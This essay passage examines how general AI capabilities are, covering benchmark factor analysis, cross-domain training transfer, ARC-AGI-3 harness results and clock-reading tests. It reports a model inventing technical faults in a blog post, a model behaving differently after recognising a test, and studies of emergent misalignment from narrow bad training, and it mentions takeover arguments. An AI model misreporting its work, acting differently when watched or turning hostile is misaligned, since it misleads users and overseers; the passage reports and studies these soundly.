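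Another of his conclusions, that models gain in one area by losing in another, is doubtful because his method produces negative correlations by itself. After removing the first component from the 19 models' scores, he finds that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. If there were only two tests and he subtracted each model's average, a model five points above its average on one test would have to be five points below it on the other. With five tests of similar weight, the remaining scores must correlate at about −0.25 on average, whether or not there is any trade-off.

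The variation in scores that the common factor doesn't explain correlates at 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and at 0.53 between school mathematics and programming. These benchmarks seem to form two groups beneath the common factor, at least among the 19 models.

### Which tests and models are in the sample

A factor summarises only the tests that researchers include in the analysis. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people design benchmarks to distinguish among current models and those they expect soon. A test that every model passes or every model fails can't do this, so the most informative tests are those on which models are improving now. Developers can see those tests and work on them.

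Most of the benchmarks also test skills that are easy to mark. Epoch AI's categories for its rank correlations are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The correlation of 0.68 across categories is evidence about whether models that are good at coding also tend to be good at mathematics. It is very little evidence about persuasion, running an organisation or commanding an army, which matter more in the takeover arguments. If benchmarks for those skills existed, their scores might fit the same factor or require a new one.

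In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) show how the choice of test can change the ranking of models. They compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles with their positions on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that were better at the puzzles weren't necessarily more popular.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three kinds of test adapted from human neuropsychology. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but their results on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher or lower. Still, a test like this could reveal a second factor if more models took it.

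Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on public leaderboards are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. A hundred versions of one model tend to share its strengths and weaknesses, so they provide much less information than a hundred independent models would. Treating them as independent in a statistical test makes the results look more certain than they are. Removing near-duplicates, as Ilić and Gignac did, reduces this problem, but it can't make models independent when their developers use the same methods and data.

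Dhar and colleagues doubt that broad ability needs a single underlying trait. In one example, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports. Another tries to raise the robot's average performance across them, and can succeed whether or not athletic intelligence exists. This is a good argument against inferring a single ability from broad success, but it doesn't show that language models lack one.

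### How a perfect correlation can hide a jagged profile

Suppose three models take a programming test and a negotiation test, both marked out of 100. They score 20, 60 and 90 at programming, but only 2, 6 and 9 at negotiation. Each negotiation score is a tenth of the programming score, so the correlation is 1 and the first component accounts for all the variance.

Standardising has removed the gap, because the analysis records only how far each model is from the three models' average on each test. The best model is 1.16 standard deviations above average at programming and at negotiation, so it looks equally good at both.

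Human scores restore the gap. Say that people average 50 on both tests, with a standard deviation of 20. The jaggedness index J, which for two tests is half the distance between a model's scores in human standard deviations, then gives a very different picture:

| Model | Raw scores (programming, negotiation) | Compared with the other models | Compared with people | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
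| First | 20, 2 | −1.28, −1.28 | −1.50, −2.40 | 0.45 |
| Second | 60, 6 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.50, −2.20 | 1.35 |
| Third | 90, 9 | 1.16, 1.16 | 2.00, −2.05 | 2.03 |

The third model is more than four times as jagged as the first, even though a single factor explains every difference between the models. If the pattern continues, we could use that factor to predict correctly that the next model will do better on both tests, but we couldn't tell from it that the third model is an excellent programmer and a hopeless negotiator.

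Adding a fourth test-taker, an average person who scores 50 on both tests, lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.01 and the first component's share from 100% to 51%, almost the lowest possible with two tests. The models' skills haven't changed, but the analysis now includes someone whose strengths follow a different pattern.

The same thing happens with real tests. Most people get nearly full marks on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the reverse, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. In 2026 researchers therefore extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability to four, and included human groups ranging from average people to committees of experts as test-takers. They named the abilities based on the benchmarks that weighed most on each: fluid intelligence, scientific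 knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (doing long tasks rather than answering questions), and legacy question-answering (mostly older tests).

The four-ability version predicted the scores left out of the analysis much better than a single ability did. By its estimates, as of late August 2026, the leading models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning but below human experts in fluid intelligence. The science result partly reflects the breadth of the models' training data. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and human experts averaged 43%, but this doesn't make the model a better research chemist.

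These estimates depend on strong assumptions because only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities. So the researchers required that experts be at least as good as less skilled people at every ability, and favoured solutions in which each new model in a family improves on the last. Both assumptions are plausible, but they build some generality into the answer. A chemist isn't necessarily better than other people at visual puzzles, and a new model can be worse than its predecessor at some tasks.

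Even with those assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed people differently from the other six, though all ten found the same four abilities and explained the scores equally well. In the six, the best models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence, while in the four they hadn't. The available scores therefore show that people and models have different profiles, but they aren't enough to measure the gap precisely.

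Haznitrama and colleagues found both a common factor and a non-human pattern in one study. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, but did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words that contained no new information.

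The researchers then compared where people and models made their mistakes. For two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the pattern of errors matched a person's about as closely as two people's patterns matched each other. For the other eight, the correlation with the human pattern was close to zero or negative. Only 11 people took part, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the arithmetic of the three models, since scores can have a strong common factor even when most of the models make different mistakes from people.

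## Whether training in one domain improves performance in others

Researchers can find out by experiment how training a model in only one skill affects its other skills, which correlations between scores don't show. They take two copies of a model, train one on mathematics, and give both the same tests in programming or law. If the trained copy does better at law, the mathematics training caused the improvement, because the copies are otherwise identical. Comparisons between different companies' models are harder to interpret because those models also differ in size, release date and budget.

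### What practice does for people

Psychologists have tested for decades whether training people in one domain improves their performance in others. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) distinguish *near transfer*, as when studying algebra helps someone with geometry, from *far transfer*, as when it helps them learn Chinese.

Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average. Chess may make people cleverer, or clever people may be more likely to become good at chess. To find out, researchers compare children who are given chess lessons with children who aren't. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of such studies for chess, music, and exercises in holding information in mind. It found small to moderate benefits, but these were smaller in the better studies, which gave the comparison group another new activity instead of nothing.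 Children who start something new may do better on tests simply because they expect to, and giving both groups a new activity cancels out that effect.

Their later analysis covers 332 samples and 21,968 people, and adds video games and physically active games. On average, training improved distant skills by 0.12 standard deviations, which is less than two points on an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15. When Gobet and Sala used only studies with an active comparison group and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect was 0.00. Training still improved skills similar to the trained one after these checks. The effects on distant skills varied between kinds of training no more than chance would produce, so there was no sign that one kind worked while the others didn't.

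Other reviews are slightly more favorable to far transfer. *Training Willpower* counts 16 meta-analyses (statistical combinations of earlier studies), of which ten found significant near transfer and four found significant far transfer. But an average of few studies can be misleading. In *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, eight trials on people with mild cognitive impairment gave an average far-transfer effect of 0.23, with a margin of error from −0.35 to 0.81. One trial reported a very large effect of 1.97, while most of the others found effects that were close to zero or differed in direction.

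People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.5, yet practising one skill barely improves very different ones. The hypothetical company A showed that skills can correlate without transfer, and this seems to be true of people. But these training programmes were fairly short, so they don't show that ten years of school has no general benefit.

### Training a model on mathematics alone

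After a language model has learned to predict text, developers have two main ways to train it further. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate written solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts problems itself, and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only on mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other learned by reinforcement from the answers alone. The table gives percentage scores on some of their tests.

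| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

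Both copies became far better at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement also improved on every other test, by 11 points in programming but by less than one point in following instructions. The copy trained by imitation got worse at several things, and its score for following instructions fell by 27 points.

A likely reason is that imitation makes all of a model's writing more like someone else's, whereas reinforcement strengthens things the model already sometimes does. Huan and colleagues checked which words became more likely after training. Reinforcement mainly affected words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "But" and "So", while imitation affected many words unrelated to the problem.

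The paper also summarises transfer in an index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. With reinforcement learning, the index for reasoning tests outside mathematics is about 80%, but most of that comes from one planning test, where the score rose to about six times its very low starting value. No other test in that group improved by more than 37%, and without the planning test the published scores give an index of about 15%.

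Reinforcement learning doesn't always transfer this well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Qwen3 model and Google's Gemma 3 received the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell.

### New skill, or better use of an old one

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more carefully controlled version with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained copies of it on 5,000 problems or prompts each. One copy's prompts came from ordinary conversation, and its reward came from a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer. The second model was never given any correct answers.

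| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement on mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement on conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. This is a strong positive result for transfer, but the last row makes it harder to interpret, because training on conversation improved mathematics almost exactly as much as training on mathematics did. The model is unlikely to have learned mathematics from conversation. More probably, it could already do a good deal of mathematics, and either kind of training taught it to use that ability.

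That explanation fits another of their findings, that about 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and programming. A whole run took around three hours on one machine. Three hours of algebra problems might teach someone who can already program to slow down and work through each step, but they wouldn't teach anyone to program.

Most of the improvement was in the model's reasoning rather than in its ability to write answers in the required form. Yin and colleagues found that, before training, the model reasoned correctly but wrote the answer incorrectly on only 1.8% of the mathematics problems. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training.

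In other experiments, the form of the answer matters much more. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports on models trained by reinforcement learning to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. Their scores on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic on which the untrained model already wrote its answers properly, they rose from 83% to 88%. That is a real gain in a neighbouring skill, and probably a better guide than the MATH-500 scores to how much the reasoning improved. Models trained only to imitate solutions gained nothing on GSM8K.

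### How transfer changes with distance

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic and a mixture of other puzzles. The logic problems were about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each row of the table is one kind of training, and each column gives the gain on one test in percentage points.

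| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training improved the model's mathematics, but only training on logic improved its logic much. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had read a lot of mathematics when it first learned to predict text, so almost any further training could bring out what it had learned. It had probably read few puzzles about knights and knaves, and had to learn those directly. If so, we should expect training to transfer strongly to skills a model already partly has and weakly to new ones.

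The figures for mathematics and science are probably too high. Before training, the copies scored about 40% on the mathematics test, but Yin and colleagues got 71.6% from the same untrained model on the same problems. The science test has four choices per question, so guessing should score 25%, but the copy trained on mathematics only rose from 10.7% to 19.6%. That gain is much more likely to come from giving more answers in a readable form than from knowing more science.

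In her debate with Narayanan, Cotra hoped that practice on video games would carry over to real work. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested a modest version of this in *GlyphBench*. They trained a model with four billion parameters on 100 simple games, drawn as grids of symbols, then gave it 3,100 reasoning problems from a separate collection. It solved 63.5% of them, up from 56.0% before training. Copies trained on mathematics and programming instead solved 62.3% and 59.0%, so games were at least as good a preparation as mathematics. But the reasoning problems resemble the training games, because they have definite answers that a computer can check and some of them are games. On SWE-bench, which consists of real software repairs, the change was inconclusive.

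*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) reports a result closer to what Cotra had in mind. Models were trained to use a teacher's comments to correct their answers in mathematics. Their first attempts at programming problems were no better than before, but they improved more when they got feedback during a conversation. Training on programming had the same effect on mathematics. If a model can carry over the ability to learn from correction, it needs less training for each new skill, but mathematics and programming are so similar that this is a limited test.

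Experiments on social skills are rarer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) covers six social tasks, two of which involve haggling over a price. Training on the first haggling task raised the score on the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. These were the largest gains between any two tasks. Training a model to arrange calendars made it much worse at one of the haggling tasks and at job interviews. Transfer therefore depended on how similar the tasks were, even within social skills.

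Transfer from checkable skills to uncheckable ones matters especially for the slow argument, because in his version Christiano expects AI to be better at what is easy to measure. In Yin and colleagues' table, mathematics training raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9, a bit less than half of what conversation training achieved. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, reached only 30.3. The conversation score is an imperfect measure because another language model picks the better reply.

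### When training makes other skills worse

Training that improves a model in one domain sometimes makes it worse in another, which researchers call *negative transfer*. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. When they trained it on mathematics first, it ended up slightly better at science than with science training alone. Testing only one order would therefore give a misleading answer about whether training on mathematics helps with science.

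A skill that a model loses during later training may still be in the model. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. Its final mathematics score was 57.7, which a short refresher course raised to 66.0. The researchers also recovered 57% of the mathematical skill lost during the question-answering training by undoing a small part of the changes to the model, without any new training. This resembles the deep reading's explanation of weak spots.

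Negative transfer also occurs much earlier, when a model first learns from text. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the belief, common among developers, that training on computer code makes models better at reasoning in general. They trained models from scratch on a collection of about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, they replaced the code with the same amount of other data from the collection. The model trained on code was much better at programming but scored 14% lower on mathematics tests on average. The two models did about equally well at school arithmetic, but the model trained on code did worse on harder problems, by as much as 47% on one set from mathematics olympiads.

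Earlier studies had found the opposite. Zhao and colleagues think this is partly because those studies counted web pages and other mixtures of code and explanation as code. Their own experiment removed only programs and kept texts that combine code with ordinary language. When they increased the share of mathematical texts that were laid out in explicit steps, mathematics scores rose by about 18% on average and programming scores barely fell. Models may therefore learn to reason from worked reasoning in any subject.

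The 14% loss also reflects the text that code displaced. Training on a page of code uses computation that could have gone to a page of mathematics, so code could improve a model's mathematics slightly and still help less than the text it replaced. A company with a fixed training budget has to make this choice, but one whose budget doubles every year can add code without removing anything.

Training can also leave other skills unchanged. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which one copy of a model became much better at predicting medical text and another at predicting Welsh. On a broad general-knowledge exam, the original model scored 49.2%, the medical copy 49.5% and the Welsh copy 49.0%. These differences are well within chance. However, the training method penalized departures from the original model, and such a penalty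 could suppress useful side effects as well as harmful ones.

### Why a change of character is different

Narrow training can have broad effects that have little to do with skill. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, models gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a reproduction with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The model gave no misaligned answers on the test before it was trained on risky financial advice, but 40.7% of its answers were misaligned afterwards.

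Later work has confirmed that this happens but found it less dependable than it first seemed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only two of twelve open models became misaligned consistently, and larger models were more susceptible. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of how long the example answers were. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned, cure them and make them misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure can wrongly classify a generally damaged model as malicious.

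Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that the model has already learned something like a villain's character from the villains in its training text, and that bad examples bring it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states this view in its title. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions that the examples imply, or to the training process itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. This suggests that the effect of the training depends heavily on what was already in the model.

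If something like the first theory is right, it explains why a disposition can spread much further than a skill. An actor told to play a villain can change every line at once because he already knows how villains talk, but telling him to play a chemist won't teach him any chemistry. Likewise, a model needs no new ability to give hostile answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives some direct evidence that disposition and skill are separate. Models mastered the task in their training data before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance.

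Emergent misalignment is therefore relevant to the fast argument's fifth premise, about what goals a system has, but doesn't support the third, which requires other abilities to grow along with skill at designing AI. Dispositions and skills do overlap, however. A tendency to work step by step and look for mistakes is a disposition, and it improves scores in mathematics, programming and many other subjects. Some of the apparent transfer of skill after reinforcement learning may be this habit spreading to every subject in which the model already had some ability.

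### What purchases of training environments show

AI companies buy or build many *training environments*, which are simulated tasks that are scored automatically. An environment might imitate an accounting program and check whether the model closed the books correctly. Burnham counts spending on such specialised data as evidence for the contingent reading, since companies would have little reason to pay for an accounting environment if training in mathematics made a model a good accountant.

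One answer is that AI companies would buy environments for training specific skills even if transfer were quite strong. Mathematics training alone gave Yin and colleagues' model nearly half of the possible improvement on the conversation test, but any company selling a chatbot would still have paid for the other half. When a skill brings in billions of dollars, a gain of two or three points can justify an expensive environment. The purchases therefore show that transfer doesn't make direct training worthless, but not that transfer is small.

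A company might also buy a hundred environments because it expects variety to produce a general improvement. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used 100 different games for a similar reason. An outsider can't tell whether such a company is training a hundred separate skills or using a hundred tasks to train one broad skill.

The amount of new training each additional skill needs would be better evidence. If a company's fiftieth environment took a tenth as much practice as its first to reach the same level, earlier training would be helping with later skills. If each environment took as much practice as the last, the contingent reading would look right. Companies could measure this, but their spending doesn't show it. Epoch AI's article quotes a related question from the writer Steve Newman, about how far developers can get simply by training on an enormous number of tasks, and calls it one of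 the trillion-dollar questions.

### How far the established transfer reaches

Near transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on similar tasks, is well established in both people and language models. For example, a model that learns to haggle in one setting gets better at haggling in another. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can also greatly improve a model's programming. This is broader transfer than most human training produces, although much of the gain probably comes from better use of abilities the model already had. Beyond these cases, results depend on the model, the order of training and the test, and some are negative. The models in these skill experiments are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and larger models might generalise better.

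None of these experiments trained a model to do AI research and then measured how well it could deceive an official, plan a campaign or run a laboratory. The fast argument's third premise depends on skill at AI research carrying over to tasks like these, unless the system builds those other skills separately or does without them.

The slow argument requires less transfer. Skill at common, profitable tasks has to transfer to rare ones, and many rare tasks resemble a common one. For example, someone who wants an AI to negotiate fishing quotas can start from a model that already negotiates prices. Where no common task is similar enough, there are years in which to pay for a training environment.

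## Whether the weak spots disappear as models advance

In May 2025 the best language models solved 3.0% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to François Chollet's original visual puzzles. Its designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Sixteen months later, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0%. If every weakness disappears like this, the uneven skills of today's models are weak evidence about the future systems in the takeover arguments.

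But that depends on what closed the gap. If models became more capable in general, weaknesses nobody has tested should be shrinking too. If developers trained models on this kind of puzzle, other weaknesses may be as bad as ever. If someone gave the models better tools or memory, the models may have had much of the ability all along.

The evidence from ARC-AGI-2 is mixed. In 2025 the winner of a public competition scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the year's main development as the "refinement loop", in which a program repeatedly tries a solution, gets feedback and improves it. Some people built these loops around commercial models, while others got competitive scores from networks with only seven million parameters and no earlier training. Networks that small can't hold a conversation, so a respectable score didn't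 require broad ability. Scores above 90% came later, from general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 5, which got 90.4% in July 2026. By then the leading companies were quoting ARC-AGI scores when they released models, which gave them a reason to train for the test.

### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. On each turn the model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted moves, and it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games and no leading model scored even 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. These are the best scores since then on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, all with its standard test software:

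| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The March figure is a later revision. ARC Prize first reported a best result of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The November figure comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi.

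The scoring makes progress look more sudden than it was. For each level that a model completes, the score is:

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that finished every level but needed twice as many actions as the human benchmark would score 25%. If its successor needed only 1.25 times as many as the benchmark, it would score 64%.

A score of 100% is also well above what most people achieve. At launch, the human baseline for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The best models therefore probably overtook the average player during 2026, although the models' scores in the table are for different games.

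### What a model can remember

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model sees and remembers. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed but did so badly on much simpler games. It traced much of the problem to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the record became too long, the harness deleted the oldest part.

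OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

Although OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, Chollet largely accepted its point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he replied that a harness must not contain knowledge about the test, but general settings available to every customer are fair.

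In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes testing the model in September with both kinds of harness. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With the Provider Adapter, the model also kept its reasoning and summarised long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
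| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better on the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than on the highest with the standard harness. Most of the remaining gap on the standard harness therefore came from poor memory. This fits the deep reading, on which poor memory can hide an ability a model already has.

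Memory doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% with similar settings, and Astra got at least 96.7% about six weeks later. They played different games, but a difference that large suggests the model itself had become much better.

A harness can also give a model a method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, compare its predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan. They report 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without retraining either. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the standard test, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The 99% is for the public games, and ARC Prize hasn't verified it. It is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used Fable 5 to replay any game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80 and kept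 the better score. But the harness didn't contain the rules of the games, only a way for the models to work them out.

Other harnesses contain more of the solution. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case the skill was mostly in the harness and didn't transfer to the unfamiliar game.

By September, Astra could build some of these aids itself. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it made tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, added combat rules and patrol movements, and then wrote another program to check its predictions. People had to set up this kind of procedure for earlier models.

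Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so this result is stronger evidence of broad ability than the total score. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

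### Practice on similar puzzles

Targeted training may also have helped. Claude Opus 5, the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained the model on similar puzzles and rewarded it for exploring and discovering rules. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

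Some evidence comes from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning uses to test models. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules before making a move when a game used common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

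If he is right, Opus 5's gain was mostly near transfer. It would be a real improvement, but we shouldn't expect to see it in a negotiation.

### Clocks and other pictures

Models have improved more slowly at reading clocks. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, he gave 180 clock faces to eleven models and five people. The best model read 13.3% correctly, and people read 89.1%. On a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct led the models with 39.4%. Stanford's AI Index put the best model at about 50% in April 2026, and *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-5.4 High. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7% by September 2026, compared with 90.7% for people. The gap between the best model and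 people has shrunk from about 76 percentage points to 24, though Safar has rerun and expanded the test since its launch, so the first and last scores aren't strictly comparable.

More reasoning doesn't seem to have been the cause, at least at first. On the earlier leaderboard, the version of Qwen 3-VL that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%, far below the version that doesn't. GPT-5 High scored 11.1%, compared with 32.8% for GPT-5 Chat.

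Illingworth's explanation is that clock faces have right answers and anyone can generate unlimited labelled examples, since a computer can draw a million clocks and label each with the correct time. Javier Conde, who worked on another study of clock reading, told IEEE Spectrum (2025) that models need extensive training and testing on varied inputs. Targeted training is therefore a plausible cause, but neither of them shows that companies did it, and models' vision may have improved generally.

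Tools help models read charts, but they help less with scientific images. thezvi reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73% on Chartography, a chart-reading test, without tools and 92% with them. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which tests scientific images, models could run code and inspect the images closely, yet the best one, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered only 64% of questions correctly in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so on two fewer questions, despite its nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Models often examined an image at length and still got the answer wrong.

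Image generators also struggle to draw clocks. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 of them for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models got all three right in 34% of images when the request gave the times in digits. Describing the positions of the hands in words, which would be enough for most people, was no better, at 30%. Adding a drawn dial for reference raised the figure to 75%. These results fit a theory, mentioned in Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*, that clock images are hard to describe accurately in language.

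### Long tasks at a computer

In July 2025 the research organisation METR compared AI models' *time horizons* in several domains. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Horizons were an hour or more on many reasoning and coding tests. They were about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen, possibly in part because the models had poor tools. Horizons were growing exponentially in most of the domains.

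Skills that improve at similar rates stay uneven. Suppose one skill has a horizon of 60 minutes, another has a horizon of 2 minutes, and both horizons double every six months. The weaker skill will take about two and a half years to reach 60 minutes, and by then the stronger one will have reached 30 hours, which is still 30 times as long.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner gives an example of how bad AI models could be at using computers. Several models were competing to sell merchandise online. Gemini sold some, then wrote a blog post reporting technical faults, including a "publish" button that didn't respond. Nearly all of these faults were imaginary, because Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place.

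OSWorld tests this kind of work. On the original 2024 version, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. On OSWorld 2.1, which isn't directly comparable, Fable 5.2 scored 89% with partial credit but 55% under strict marking, according to thezvi. We would expect about this gap if each task had five independent parts and the model got each part right 89% of the time, because it would then get all five right 56% of the time.

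Newer models aren't always much better at longer work. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* measures how much money a model has after running a simulated vending-machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, only slightly more than the older Opus 4.7, which averaged $10,937.

Fable 5.2 then did poorly. Andon Labs reported that the model recognised the test and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40% more for its stock and had trouble with memory. Some of this may have been a reaction to being tested, and it might have earned more if it had trusted the situation. But excessive suspicion would also hurt a real business.

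### Why new tests keep finding failures

Safar designed ClockBench to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it makes a new test as models master the old one. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who saw only the newest score would have had a very different impression of the model from someone who saw all three.

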